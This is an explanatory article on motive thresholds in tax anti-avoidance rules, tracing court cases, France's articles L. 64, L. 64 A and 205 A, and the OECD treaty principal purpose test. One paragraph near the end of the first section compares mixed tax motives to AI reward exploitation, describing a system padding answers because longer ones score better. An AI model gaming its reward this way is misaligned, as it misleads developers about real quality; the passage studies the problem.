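# Sole, main or one of the main purposes: motive thresholds in anti-avoidance rules and their application to AI reward exploitation

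## What is a purpose threshold, and why do anti-avoidance rules have one?

An anti-avoidance rule lets the state disregard an act, or refuse a tax advantage, even though the act complies with the letter of the law. A tax advantage is any reduction, refund, deferral or deduction that leaves the taxpayer owing less than under the comparison the rule prescribes. Most general anti-avoidance rules apply only if obtaining the advantage was a sufficiently important purpose of the act, and the purpose threshold is how important it must have been. Some rules require it to be the only purpose, some the main purpose, and others just one of the main purposes. The choice of threshold matters only when the taxpayer wanted both the tax saving and something else.

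### Avoidance and the limits of detailed rules

Tax avoidance reduces tax by legal means, whereas tax evasion uses fraud, concealment or misrepresentation and is generally a crime. Arnold (2019), in *Protecting the Tax Base of Developing Countries*, a United Nations guide for tax officials, illustrates what counts as evasion with a fictional designer called Esther. She evades tax when she leaves a client's payment of 10,000 off her tax return. Later she spends 10,000 on a trip to Paris, where she spends about half her time sightseeing, and deducts 7,500 as a business expense. The tax officials will accept only 5,000, but her claim is not evasion because the right share is a matter of opinion.

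Avoidance can take much more planning than Esther's trip. In *Newton v Federal Commissioner of Taxation* (1958), an Australian case appealed to the Privy Council in London, three private companies that dealt in motor cars had made large profits. If they paid the profits out as dividends, their wealthy shareholders would owe tax at 75 per cent. If they kept the profits, the companies would owe the same. One of the companies therefore attached special dividends of nearly £460,000 in total to 80,000 of its shares, and the shareholders sold those shares to a company named Pactolus for about that sum. Pactolus collected the dividend, while the shareholders received capital from the sale instead of income from a dividend. Because Pactolus dealt in shares, it could deduct its £380,000 loss on reselling them from the dividend, and it owed tax on only £80,000. Most of the money then went back into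 the motor company through an issue of new shares. Every step was genuine, and the tax commissioner could object only under a general anti-avoidance section in the Australian statute.

A legislature can respond to such a scheme with a detailed rule against it. England relied on rules of this sort at the time of the case and had no general anti-avoidance rule. But a detailed rule gives planners something definite to plan around. When they find a way past it, the government amends the law, and they then find a way past the amendment. As Arnold puts it, the government is always one step behind. Longer legislation does not solve this, because it is also more complicated, and the complications sometimes create new gaps. Courts that read tax statutes literally make the problem worse.

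Some countries have rules against "wash" sales, in which an owner sells an asset to book a loss and buys the same or a similar asset shortly before or afterwards. These rules typically disallow the loss if the sale and the purchase fall within a fixed number of days. An owner can still claim the loss by waiting one day longer. It is unclear whether a general anti-avoidance rule should deny the loss in that case, because a fixed period implies that dealings outside it are safe.

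### Why not strike at every tax saving?

The opposite remedy would be a rule that cancelled every advantage a taxpayer set out to obtain. It would leave no gaps, but it would also catch many people who have done nothing objectionable. The law of most countries recognises a right to arrange one's affairs so as to pay less tax. Arnold gives the example of a professional who could earn a large income but takes up subsistence farming instead. No one thinks the state should go on taxing the income the farmer has given up. Governments also offer tax incentives so that people will act on them. An investor who buys only because of the incentive is acting mainly to reduce tax, but is also doing what the legislature wanted.

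Business decisions raise the same difficulty, though less obviously. A company that borrows can usually deduct the interest, and its directors know this when they choose between borrowing and issuing shares. In the Court of Appeal of England and Wales' *The Commissioners for HMRC v Burlington Loan Management DAC* (2026), Lady Justice Falk repeated her earlier view that it is unrealistic to expect the deduction to play no part in that choice, and that directors might well be wrong to ignore it.

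So the rule has to separate abusive acts from ordinary ones, and the tax result cannot do this because both usually lower the bill. This is the main reason drafters turn to purpose. In *Newton*, the Privy Council considered the objection that the Australian section, which covered any arrangement with the "purpose or effect" of avoiding tax, would cover many innocent transactions. It replied that the section applied only if one could tell from the outward steps that the parties had chosen that particular way of doing things in order to avoid tax. The section did not apply to a sale of shares just before a dividend, or to a father's declaration of trust in favour of his wife and daughter, because ordinary business or family dealing could explain them. It did apply to the circular movement of cheques through Pactolus. The motor companies needed new capital, but the Privy Council held that avoiding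 tax did not have to be the sole purpose.

That last step raises the question of how much tax purpose is enough. An IMF technical note on designing general anti-avoidance rules treats the line as a matter of degree, and a legislature tries to specify that degree with a purpose threshold.

### Purpose, motive and effect

An effect is whatever an act brings about, foreseen or not. In the High Court of Australia's *Mills v Commissioner of Taxation* (2012), Justice Gageler defined a purpose as a consequence that a person intends an action to have, and added that people often intend several consequences at once. A motive is the reason the person wants that consequence. JWS (2024), commenting on a later decision of the same court, adds "means", the way a person pursues the purpose.

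Suppose a woman sells shares shortly before a dividend to avoid the tax on it, and wants the money for her daughter's schooling. The lower tax bill is an effect of the sale, and it is also a purpose because she aimed at it. The schooling is her motive, but saving tax is still a purpose of the sale. If her neighbour sells shares in the same company on the same day because he needs cash and has forgotten about the dividend, his sale has the same effect, but saving tax is not one of its purposes.

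Australian judges infer purpose from the outward facts of the scheme, while English judges begin with what the taxpayer actually intended. The thresholds rank in the same order under both approaches.

### The ladder of wordings

The strictest wording is the sole-purpose test, which an act meets only if any purpose other than the tax advantage was negligible or absent. French law long used this wording before adding a lower threshold alongside it. Arnold expects a sole-purpose test to achieve little on its own, because abusive transactions often have a commercial purpose as well as a tax one.

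A somewhat lower threshold requires tax to be the essential purpose. In the ordinary sense of "essential", this allows other purposes if they are minor. The commentary on the OECD's model treaty, on which most bilateral tax treaties are based, describes a person who acts through an entity created "essentially to obtain treaty benefits" that would not be available directly (quoted in van den Hurk 2021, *Tax Treaties and Abuse*). Essential purpose is less well established as a separate threshold than the others, and Arnold's classification does not include it.

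The main-purpose test requires tax to be the leading purpose, though the other purposes may be substantial. Drafters write "main", "primary", "principal" or "dominant", apparently with the same meaning. The test is weak because some transactions always have a respectable leading purpose. People borrow to raise money and buy shares to acquire an investment, so the test can miss a loan with terms designed to generate excessive interest deductions.

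The one-of-the-main-purposes test applies even if a commercial purpose was equally important or more so. The treaty between the United Kingdom and Ireland adopted this lower threshold for relief on interest in 1998. The 1976 text withheld the relief only if someone had created or assigned the debt "mainly" to take advantage of it, and not for genuine commercial reasons. The new text withholds it if taking advantage of the relief was "the main purpose or one of the main purposes" of any person concerned, and no longer has an exemption for commercial reasons.

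Any purpose that is more than incidental meets the lowest threshold. New Zealand's general anti-avoidance rule uses this threshold, as does the Australian provision at issue in *Mills*, which protects the system of credits that shareholders receive for tax their company has already paid. That provision covers a purpose of obtaining such credits "whether or not the dominant purpose but not including an incidental purpose".

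Each wording catches everything that the stricter ones above it catch, and more. If tax was the only purpose of an act, it was also the essential one. An essential purpose outweighs every other, so it is the main one. The main purpose is one of the main purposes, and a main purpose is not incidental. None of these steps works in reverse. Arnold considers the word "sole" probably meaningless in South African and Hong Kong rules that refer to a "sole or main" or "sole or dominant" purpose, because no court would find that an act's only purpose was not its main one.

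The thresholds nest as long as each one measures a purpose's weight, but "incidental" can mean something else. In *Mills*, the High Court of Australia treated a purpose as incidental if it does no more than further some other purpose or follow from it, and held that this can be true even of a purpose central to the design of a scheme. On that view, a weighty purpose might still be incidental, and the lowest threshold could fail to catch an act that a higher one would catch.

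### The second filter

A low threshold on its own would recreate the problem of a rule that catches every tax saving. Parties who knew that a transaction would produce a tax benefit can seldom plausibly claim that the benefit was not one of their main purposes, and mergers, reorganisations and loans nearly always involve some tax planning. Most general rules therefore add an object-and-purpose condition, which requires the advantage to be contrary to what the law granting it was meant to achieve.

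Once a tax advantage is found, a typical anti-avoidance rule applies two tests. The first concerns how important the advantage was among the taxpayer's purposes. The second concerns whether lawmakers would have wanted someone in the taxpayer's position to have it. An investor who buys solely for a tax incentive fails the first test but is still protected by the second.

The general anti-abuse rule in the OECD's model treaty combines both filters. It denies a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining the benefit was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement, unless granting it would accord with the object and purpose of the treaty's provisions. Van den Hurk finds the exception hard to apply because neither the treaty's text nor the official commentary gives much guidance on what that object and purpose is.

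The Court of Appeal of England and Wales decided *Burlington* on the second filter alone. An Irish investment company had bought, from a company in the Cayman Islands, a claim to interest owed by the insolvent British arm of the bank Lehman Brothers. The seller stood to lose 20 per cent of the interest to British withholding tax, but the buyer could reclaim that tax under Britain's treaty with Ireland. The buyer paid £83.55 million for interest that came to £90.7 million, so with the tax relief it would make about £7 million. Without the relief it would receive £72.6 million and make a loss. The tax authority argued that obtaining the relief must have been a main purpose of the purchase, because the whole profit depended on it. The court left that point undecided. It held that, even if the authority was right, the buyer had not "taken advantage" of the treaty in the relevant sense, because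 the treaty existed to encourage Irish residents to make investments of this sort.

The general anti-avoidance rules of Australia and Hong Kong lack the second filter and rely on purpose alone, so the threshold matters much more. Arnold warns that if tax officials apply such a rule to a harmless transaction that meets the purpose test, the courts have no legal basis for stopping them.

### Three readings of "main"

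The word "main" is ambiguous, as an invented example shows. A company is considering moving its warehouses into a separate subsidiary. The reorganisation would cost 5 units. It would produce a tax gain and also a commercial gain, because the warehouses would be easier to manage. The company knows about both gains, wants both, and will go ahead if together they exceed the cost. The table gives four versions of the case. For now, "main" means the purpose with the largest share.

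| Tax gain / commercial gain | Would it go ahead without the tax gain? | Would it go ahead without the commercial gain? | Thresholds that the tax purpose meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 4 | No | Yes | Main; one of the main; more than incidental |
| 4 / 6 | Yes | No | One of the main; more than incidental |
| 4 / 4 | No | No | One of the main; more than incidental |
| 0.5 / 9.5 | Yes | No | None |

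Tax is not the sole purpose in any of these cases, and the commercial gain is never so small that tax would be the essential purpose. In the last case the tax saving is presumably incidental, but a rule with no threshold would still catch it.

Reading "main" as the largest share is probably the most natural choice. Eggleston, Leslie and Cooper (2024) adopt it in their account of an Australian case about the company Mylan, writing that the tax benefit must be the "ruling or most influential purpose". The 6/4 case passes and the 4/6 case does not. In the 4/4 case neither purpose is larger, and Arnold comes to the same conclusion about a transaction with three equal purposes. With more than two purposes, the result depends on how they are grouped. If tax makes up 40 per cent and two commercial purposes 30 per cent each, tax is the largest single purpose. But courts usually combine the commercial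 purposes, which then outweigh tax by 60 to 40.

A purpose might instead count as main if it was decisive for the choice. Under this but-for test, the tax purpose is main if the company would not have acted without the tax gain, which is true in both the 6/4 and 4/4 cases. The 4/4 case is awkward because the commercial gain was decisive too. The two gains are equal, and either alone would be 4 against a cost of 5, so the company would not have reorganised without the tax saving, or for the tax saving alone. The buyer in *Burlington* was in a similar position, since it needed both the £18.1 million of relief and the £72.6 million of other interest to cover its price, though those two amounts were far from equal.

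Australian courts reject this reading for their dominant-purpose rule. In *Minerva Financial Group Pty Ltd v Commissioner of Taxation* (2024), the Federal Court of Australia held that the rule depends on what the taxpayer was aiming at and is not a but-for test, so it is not enough that the taxpayer would have done something else without the tax benefit. Changing the numbers gives another reason for caution, because the decisive gain need not be the larger one. With a tax gain of 0.5 and a commercial gain of 4.8, the reorganisation goes ahead only because of the tax, yet the tax is less than a tenth of what the company gets out of it. With a tax gain of 8 and a commercial gain of 6, the tax is the larger part, but the company would have gone ahead without it.

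Finally, "main" can mean important in its own right, regardless of the act's other purposes. On this reading 6/4, 4/6 and 4/4 all pass, and only 0.5/9.5 fails. This reading suits the one-of-the-main-purposes test, under which an act can have several main purposes. If it were also applied to a rule about *the* main purpose, there would be almost no difference between the two tests. It also has the vaguest boundary, because the tax saving becomes important enough somewhere between a gain of 0.5 and a gain of 4, but the figures don't determine where.

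Mixed motives raise the same question about artificial intelligence. Developers train and grade AI systems by a reward, a score that stands in for what they want. Reward exploitation (also called reward hacking or specification gaming) means raising that score without achieving what the developers meant it to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one form, in which a system pads its answers because longer ones tend to score better. If a system writes a long answer partly because the reader needs the detail and partly because long answers tend to score better, someone has to decide how strong the second motive must be for the answer to count as exploitation.

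## How did France add a principal-purpose test to its sole-purpose test?

The Finance Act for 2019 (the law of 28 December 2018) kept France's sole-purpose test in article L. 64 of the tax procedure code and added a main-purpose test in a new article L. 64 A, although the change is often described as a replacement. The Act also added a separate rule for corporate income tax, article 205 A of the general tax code. For most taxes, the French administration therefore has two general anti-avoidance rules with different thresholds. The sole-purpose test is harder to meet and carries the heavier penalty.

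### The wording of the three articles

French lawyers call this kind of avoidance *abus de droit*, or abuse of law. L. 64 allows the administration to disregard two kinds of act: fictitious acts, such as a lease between people who never meant to be landlord and tenant, and genuine acts that exploit the letter of the law. The purpose threshold matters only for the second kind. The Comité de l'abus de droit fiscal, a committee that gives opinions on these disputes, sets out the text in its annual report, *Rapport annuel 2025* (2025). The taxpayer must be seeking to benefit from a literal application of a text or decision, contrary to its authors' objectives, and there must be no other motive ("aucun autre motif") that could have inspired the act than avoiding or reducing tax.

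L. 64 A repeats the object-and-purpose condition of L. 64 word for word. Its threshold is different, because it covers acts whose principal motive ("motif principal") is to avoid or reduce tax. It also omits fictitious acts. Both articles measure the saving against the tax that the person would normally have borne without the act, given their real situation or activities.

Article 205 A, which France copied almost word for word from an EU directive, sets an even lower threshold. It applies if the tax advantage was the main objective of an arrangement, or one of its main objectives, and the arrangement lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality. Lemaire (2020), in *Directive “ATAD”*, stresses that L. 64 A has no "one of" clause, so it applies only if the tax motive outweighs every other.

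France added L. 64 A even though the directive dealt only with companies and did not require it. Lemaire, who works at the Paris administrative court of appeal, says France did this to treat taxpayers equally. A sole trader pays income tax on business profits, while a company with an identical business pays corporate tax. Without L. 64 A, the tax administration could have challenged the company's arrangement by proving a mainly fiscal purpose, but would have had to prove an exclusively fiscal purpose to challenge the trader's.

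| | L. 64 | L. 64 A | 205 A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required weight of the tax purpose | No other motive | Principal motive | Main objective, or one of them |
| Taxes | All | All except corporate income tax, as the administration reads it | Corporate income tax |
| Automatic surcharge | 80%, or 40% in some cases | None | None |
| Opinion of the abuse-of-law committee | Available | Available | Not available |
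| Start | Present wording from a law of 2008 | Acts from 1 January 2020, in reassessments notified from 1 January 2021 | Financial years beginning from 1 January 2019 |

Both date conditions for L. 64 A must be met, so a gift made in December 2019 is outside the article however late the reassessment comes. Article 205 A has no such protection for old transactions, so the administration can apply it to an arrangement from 2010 that still lowers a company's taxable profit for 2019.

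### The failed attempt of 2013

Parliament had first tried simply to amend L. 64 itself. Article 100 of the finance bill for 2014 would have replaced "no other motive" with "principal motive". Deputies in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, had argued for such a change in an amendment to that bill. They thought a company could defeat L. 64 too easily, because a single non-tax argument was enough, even a tenuous one about a vague management need.

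Members of both houses who opposed the bill referred it to the Conseil constitutionnel, which checks whether statutes comply with the French constitution. They argued that article 100 interfered with the taxpayer's freedom to choose the least taxed route for a transaction, and that it was too imprecise for a rule that leads to punishment.

In decision 2013-685 DC of 29 December 2013, the Conseil struck the article down as too imprecise. The Conseil reasoned that the legislature must write statutes precisely enough to protect people against arbitrary application, must not leave officials or courts to settle what the constitution reserves to statute, and must define offences in clear and precise terms. It found that changing "no other motive" to "principal motive" would give the tax administration considerable discretion. The procedure could apply to every tax on businesses and individuals.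 After a finding of abuse, the taxpayer would owe the tax itself, interest of 0.40 per cent a month, and a surcharge of 80 per cent of the tax, reduced to 40 per cent if the administration could not show that the taxpayer was the main instigator of the abuse or its main beneficiary. The Conseil held that, given those consequences, the legislature could not define abuse by a principal motive.

If a taxpayer avoided €100,000 and was reassessed three years later, the surcharge would be €80,000 and the interest €14,400, for a total bill of €194,400 including the tax. Under article 100, whether the taxpayer owed the surcharge could have depended on which of two real motives an official judged stronger.

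The Conseil based its reasoning on the combination of a vague threshold and a severe penalty, and did not hold that a main-purpose test is always unconstitutional. Because it found the imprecision sufficient, it did not rule on the other objections, including the one about the freedom to choose the least taxed route.

Some deputies tried again the next year with *Amendement n° II-CF146* (Alauzet and Sas, 2014), which would have covered acts with avoidance as their "preponderant" object and effect. The amendment, which failed, would have changed the adjective in L. 64 but apparently left the surcharge as it was, so it is hard to see how it would have met the Conseil's objection.

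### A lower threshold without the automatic surcharge

The 2018 law did not extend the surcharge for abuse of law to the new principal-purpose test in article L. 64 A. Article 1729 of the general tax code imposes the surcharge, at 80 or 40 per cent, for abuse of law "within the meaning of article L. 64", and Parliament did not add a reference to L. 64 A. If the administration wins under L. 64 A, the taxpayer owes the tax and the interest. Under L. 64, the surcharge also applies without further proof, and only the rate remains to be decided.

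Penalties remain possible under L. 64 A, but they are the ordinary ones and need their own justification. The rate is 40 per cent for a deliberate breach, where the administration must prove an intention to escape tax. It rises to 80 per cent for fraudulent manoeuvres, where the administration must also prove conduct meant to mislead it or hamper its checks. The administration accepts in its guidance, *Procédure de l'abus de droit fiscal* (Bulletin officiel des finances publiques, January 2020), that officials may not impose either penalty merely because L. 64 A applies.

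Olivier Fouquet, a former head of the finance section of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, thought this made no real difference. As Lemaire reports his argument, someone who acts mainly to avoid tax, against the aims of the statute, can hardly have done so by accident. The officials would then have to impose a penalty of at least 40 per cent, since in principle they may not waive a penalty that is due. The rates are the same as those under L. 64, so Fouquet expected the Conseil constitutionnel to strike down what he called the "mini-abuse of law" once a case reached it.

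Lemaire concedes most of this. He too finds it hard to imagine a reassessment under L. 64 A that would not justify the 40 per cent penalty, and he calls the lack of automatic penalties largely an optical illusion. He still doubts that the article is unconstitutional, because the Conseil constitutionnel reviews the statute, and under the statute any penalty depends on how officials assess a particular taxpayer's behaviour. The twin rule for companies, Article 205 A, is also almost entirely exempt from the Conseil's review because it faithfully reproduces a clear and unconditional directive. Striking down L. 64 A alone would therefore bring back the unequal treatment of traders and companies that it was meant to prevent.

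Fouquet may also move too quickly from wanting to pay less tax to knowingly breaking the rules. A taxpayer might disclose a whole transaction, believe on professional advice that the text permits it, and turn out to be wrong about the legislature's aims. That taxpayer's principal motive was to save tax, but it is less obvious that the breach was deliberate. It is unclear how often such cases arise, and the distinction matters only if courts demand real proof that the breach was deliberate. *Nouvelles règles anti-abus*, a February 2019 CMS article by the tax lawyer Sarah Dardour-Attali, notes that an appeal court in Nantes once inferred from the criteria for abuse that the 40 per cent surcharge applied. Dardour-Attali thought, without being certain, that this approach could not survive under the new rules because it would make the penalty automatic after all.

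An act whose only purpose is to save tax can satisfy both L. 64 and L. 64 A, which gives the administration another route to the 80 per cent surcharge. Lemaire suggests that the administration might claim the tax under L. 64 A, where proof is easier, and then claim the surcharge on the ground that the act is also an abuse within the meaning of L. 64. If the surcharge claim failed, the administration would still keep the tax. The wording of article 1729 does not clearly rule out this approach.

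The surcharge under L. 64 is less settled than it was in 2013. LPA Law's *Majoration pour abus de droit et proportionnalité* (2025) reports a decision that requires judges to check whether the surcharge is proportionate. The Conseil d'État has always refused to adjust it because it considers that the law's fixed rates already ensure proportionality.

### What the administration must prove

Under the 2020 guidance, the administration must prove both an objective and a subjective element to establish abuse of law. The objective element is the use of a legal text against its author's intentions. The subjective element, for L. 64 A, is that the taxpayer's main motive was to avoid tax. Taxpayers may still choose the legal form that incurs the least tax, as long as neither the choice nor the conditions that make it possible are artificial.

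The guidance then limits L. 64 A to acts or arrangements without economic substance. This limit is not in the article's text; the guidance bases it on the parliamentary debates. It uses the commentary on article 205 A for this limit, so the two new rules should apply to the same kind of scheme.

Two examples concern temporary usufruct, the right to use an asset or take its income for a set period while someone else keeps the underlying ownership. In the first, a parent gives an adult child the usufruct of a home for some years. Because the child is no longer part of the parent's tax household, the gift reduces the parent's annual tax on real-estate wealth, sometimes substantially. Under the guidance, the gift is not abusive if the parent wanted to help pay for the child's studies by letting the child live in the property or collect the rent. This would not apply if the parent could take the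 gift back at will.

In the second example, the donor gives the usufruct to a charity. Even if this saves a very large amount of tax, the gift is safe if the donor irrevocably gives up the income for the whole period, because according to the guidance the donor has a valid charitable aim that is "non négligeable" (not negligible).

The guidance doesn't compare the strength of the two motives in either example. A parent might save €20,000 a year in tax by giving up €12,000 a year in rent, and might never have thought of the gift without an adviser's calculation. Under the guidance, the outcome seems to depend on whether the rent really goes to the recipient. The object-and-purpose condition could explain this, since it can protect even a scheme whose essential purpose is to save tax. But in the charity example the guidance bases its conclusion on purpose, using a standard very close to the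 one courts apply under the older sole-purpose test.

### How much lies between "exclusive" and "principal"?

Courts apply the "no other motive" test in L. 64 by comparing the taxpayer's position before and after the act, leaving tax aside. If little has changed, they treat the purpose as exclusively fiscal. This avoids a literal reading, which would make L. 64 almost useless, as the deputies of 2013 feared. In *Garnier Choiseul* (2013) the Conseil d'État accepted that the purpose can be exclusively fiscal even where the taxpayer gained a non-tax advantage, if that advantage is negligible and out of all proportion to the tax advantage. Lemaire's explanation is that a benefit that small is a welcome side effect and cannot really have been a goal.

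The Conseil d'État was similarly strict on 29 November 2024, in a case that LPA Law's *Répression de l'abus de droit fiscal* (2025) discusses. The case involved subsidiaries and sub-subsidiaries meant to promote a French company's business abroad, which the parent company's officers had previously done directly. The taxpayer pointed to a non-tax benefit, lower social charges on salaries, but the court did not accept that this disproved an exclusively fiscal motive.

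Proof is easier still if the administration can show an artificial arrangement, such as a chain of transactions through companies with no substance created for the occasion. According to Lemaire, courts then presume that the purpose was exclusively fiscal unless the taxpayer proves otherwise. They also take it as settled that the arrangement defeats the intention behind the text, because lawmakers must have had real situations in mind. CMS objects that this merges two separate conditions.

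Naming another motive without evidence for it does not help either. The Comité de l'abus de droit fiscal's *Séance n° 3 du 19 mars 2026* (2026) contains an opinion about a man who sold a lubricants business to a Swiss company in 2014 but kept the trade mark. He licensed it to the business for €90,000 a year, and in 2021 sold it for €6 million less the royalties received. The buyer had deposited the full €6 million in 2014. A tax exemption was available to people who had carried on a professional activity for at least five years with annual receipts of up to €90,000. The administration concluded that the licence hid a deferred sale and that the royalties were really instalments. The man replied that he and the buyer had needed to work in partnership, and that an outright sale in 2014 would have suited him better financially. The committee found too little evidence for these explanations to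 show any motive other than tax, and it approved the 80 per cent surcharge.

So L. 64 already reaches further than its wording suggests, and the question is what L. 64 A adds. Take an arrangement that saves €100,000 in tax. If it also brings a commercial gain of €1,000, the gain is probably negligible and L. 64 applies. If the gain is €150,000, tax is unlikely to be the principal motive, and neither article applies. L. 64 A seems to be for the cases in between, say a gain of €30,000, which is too large to ignore but much smaller than the tax saving. (Courts do not decide by amounts alone, so these figures only mark out the area.)

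The guidance makes that area harder to identify. It assigns cases with nil or negligible non-tax effects to L. 64 alone, but it also limits L. 64 A to acts without economic substance. Suppose an arrangement produces a real gain of €30,000. If that gain gives it some economic substance, the guidance puts it outside L. 64 A. If not, its economic effects are presumably negligible and it belongs under L. 64. Taken strictly, the two statements leave almost no cases for L. 64 A.

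The limit could have some effect where an arrangement brings a real benefit through artificial steps. For example, a group might route payments through a foreign company that does €30,000 worth of genuine administration, although nobody would have placed it in the chain for that reason. One could then call the company's position artificial without calling its work negligible. Courts may well read "economic substance" in some such way, or decide that the limit has no basis in the text of L. 64 A. For now, the guidance makes the tests look closer than the words "exclusive" and "principal" suggest.

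Lemaire finds a similar narrowing in the administration's guidance on article 205 A and considers it a mistake. The guidance describes the condition as a tax advantage that was *the* main objective and omits the words "one of the main objectives".

### Objections and the ministers' replies

Much of the early worry was about families passing on property. French parents commonly give their children the bare ownership of a house and keep the usufruct for life. When the parent dies, the usufruct ends and the children have full ownership without further tax. In January 2019 the deputy Louis Aliot asked what Parliament had intended, in an exchange recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *La redéfinition de l'abus de droit en matière fiscale*. He quoted the Cercle des fiscalistes, a group of tax specialists, who had written that for any fairly complex scheme it would be hard to tell whether the main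 objective was the transaction itself or its tax advantage.

The minister replied in June that L. 64 A did not target gifts with a reserved usufruct, so long as they were not fictitious. Other tax provisions had encouraged such gifts for years, and Parliament had left those provisions unchanged. The minister also promised that from 2021 the administration would use the new power in a "measured" way, without upsetting taxpayers' estate planning. The reply is fairly strong for this type of gift because it rests on the object-and-purpose condition, but for other transactions it is only a promise of restraint.

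Another deputy, Typhanie Degois, asked in the Assemblée nationale's *Clarification de l'administration fiscale sur l'abus de droit* which acts counted as principally tax-driven. She pointed out that assessments could vary from one tax office to the next and that the Conseil constitutionnel had already rejected a similar provision. The minister replied that no general list was possible because each case depended on its facts, and cited two safeguards. Before acting, a taxpayer can request an advance ruling that binds the administration in a later audit. In a dispute, the taxpayer can go to the abuse-of-law committee.

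The minister gave a reasonable but limited answer, and conceded a good deal by confirming that officials would have to decide case by case. The Conseil had objected in 2013 that a principal-motive test leaves too much to officials. The difference since then was the penalty. The advance ruling reduces the uncertainty for people who can plan ahead. If someone describes a transaction fully and the administration does not answer within six months, the administration cannot use L. 64 or L. 64 A against that transaction.

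The committee is a weaker safeguard than it used to be. Its members come from the senior courts, the legal and accounting professions and the universities. Its opinion once determined who carried the burden of proof in court, but under the same 2018 law the administration carries the burden whatever the committee concludes. Lemaire notes that this helps taxpayers who lose before the committee, but also gives the administration less reason to drop a case when the committee disagrees with it.

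Practitioners also objected to the number of rules. CMS listed several French and treaty provisions that define a mainly fiscal purpose in similar but not identical terms, so officials and courts might interpret each one differently. The administration might also be able to pick whichever rule suited it. The new rules could also have criminal consequences, because a law of October 2018 required the administration to pass files to prosecutors where it had applied certain surcharges to more than €100,000 of tax. L. 64 requires an official of a certain rank to approve the procedure, and Dardour-Attali regretted that the legislature had not required this for the new rules.

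The boundary between L. 64 A and article 205 A is also uncertain. L. 64 A applies "subject to" article 205 A, which the administration takes to mean that L. 64 A never applies to corporate tax. But article 205 A covers "arrangements", and French courts normally use that word for a series of acts. If both readings are right, neither article would cover a single act that a company carried out for a principally fiscal purpose. The administration avoids this result by applying article 205 A to isolated acts too, which Lemaire finds questionable.

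### What has happened in practice

The abuse-of-law committee received 24 new cases in 2025 and examined 30, some of them from the year before. It gave 13 opinions in favour of the administration and 17 against. Twelve of the 17 came from two disputes in which several connected taxpayers each had a separate file. Counting each of those disputes once reduces the opinions against the administration to seven.

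The committee's statistics do not separate cases under the new article, L. 64 A, from those under L. 64, and its review of the year describes no L. 64 A cases. About half of the 30 files are unlikely to have been based on L. 64 A, because they involved disguised gifts or allegedly fictitious loans, leases and civil partnerships. In one, a couple had registered their partnership in hospital a few weeks before one of them died. The committee did not accept that the partnership was fictitious, given the couple's long relationship and close financial ties.

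In other recent cases the acts were too old for the principal-purpose test. The Comité de l'abus de droit fiscal's *Séance n° 1 du 19 mars 2026* (2026) deals with a woman who controlled a property company and rented a house from it under a lease of October 2019. The company spent far more on renovation than it received in rent, and she deducted her share of the losses from income from other properties, a deduction unavailable to an owner who lives in her own house. The committee found an exclusively fiscal purpose under L. 64, although the administration had not disputed the amount of the rent.

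The cases in which the administration could have used L. 64 A but still chose L. 64 are more telling. In one, an accountant who was the only shareholder of her firm had it buy back half her shares for about €638,000 in December 2021. The firm cancelled those shares and issued the same number of new ones to her on the same day. She still owned the whole firm, but had received the money as a capital gain with an 85 per cent allowance instead of as a dividend. The committee agreed that her only motive was to reduce tax. It nevertheless advised against the administration, because she had paid €161,027 and would have owed only €98,745 on a dividend under the ordinary flat-rate rules. The lower motive threshold in L. 64 A would not have helped the administration, since that article also requires a tax saving.

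The principal-purpose test might have helped the administration in two other disputes over share buy-backs. In October 2020, a flooring contractor took €249,900 out of his company. He was 57, had suffered health problems after an accident at work, and explained that he was preparing to hand the business on. The Comité de l'abus de droit fiscal's *Séance n° 10 du 13 novembre 2025* (2025) covers the other case, in which a son had received the family building company from his parents on condition that he compensate his sister. A buy-back in October 2022 gave him the money. The administration argued in both cases that the purpose was exclusively fiscal, but the committee disagreed.

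Under L. 64 A the administration could have accepted that the son needed to pay his sister and still argued that he chose a buy-back over a dividend mainly because of the tax. It might still have lost, because it would also have had to show that the operation was artificial and contrary to the legislature's aims. The legislature has deliberately taxed buy-backs as capital gains since 2015, and the committee holds that a shareholder's choice of the less taxed way to take money out of a company is not in itself an abuse.

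Commentators disagreed in advance about which article the tax administration would prefer. Laurent Olléon expected officials to use L. 64 whenever they thought they could prove an exclusive purpose, because the 80 per cent surcharge would then be certain. Lemaire thought it more rational to secure the tax itself under the easier test in L. 64 A, since the surcharge is lost if a court cancels the tax. The buy-back cases fit Olléon's prediction better. They are also consistent with the administration's own guidance, under which cases with nil or negligible non-tax effects belong under L. 64. No judgment applying L. 64 A seems to have become widely known by late 2026, almost six years after the first reassessments under it became possible, so French courts may not yet have had to decide how much stronger than the other motives a "principal" one must be.

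## What does "one of the principal purposes" require in tax treaties and EU law?

The principal purpose test, now the usual anti-abuse rule in tax treaties, requires only that obtaining the treaty benefit was one of the main purposes of an arrangement, so a country can refuse the benefit even if a commercial purpose mattered more. Despite its name, the test has a lower threshold than France's article L. 64 A. EU law now uses the same threshold as the treaty test, although the EU's highest court first used stricter wordings.

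Tax treaties exist mainly to stop two countries from taxing the same income in full. The country where the income arises (the source state) often agrees to reduce or give up its withholding tax on payments to residents of the other country. Taxpayers can exploit this in two ways. In treaty shopping, someone from a third country sets up a paper company in one of the treaty countries to get the lower rate. In rule shopping, a genuine resident chooses whichever kind of payment the treaty taxes least. For example, an investor might lend money to a foreign company instead of buying its shares because the treaty allows a 15 per cent tax on dividends and none on interest.

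The OECD's *Preventing the Granting of Treaty Benefits in Inappropriate Circumstances, Action 6* (2015) introduced the principal purpose test against both practices. The test is now article 29(9) of the OECD's 2017 model treaty and article 7 of the Multilateral Instrument, which lets countries amend many of their bilateral treaties at once. Cohen (2026), in *Crystals and Mud in International Taxation*, reports that countries have added the test to more than 2,300 treaties since 2015. They could have combined it with a list of objective conditions for receiving benefits, such as a stock-exchange listing, but by 2022 only about 75 of the 2,385 treaties that met the OECD's minimum standard included both. The United States rejected the test.

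### What each phrase requires, and of whom

The test doesn't define its main terms, so much of its interpretation depends on the OECD's Commentary, which is persuasive but not binding. *Proposed General Anti-avoidance Rule* (2017), by the UN Committee of Experts on International Cooperation in Tax Matters, reproduces the relevant part because the committee was proposing the same test for the UN's model treaty.

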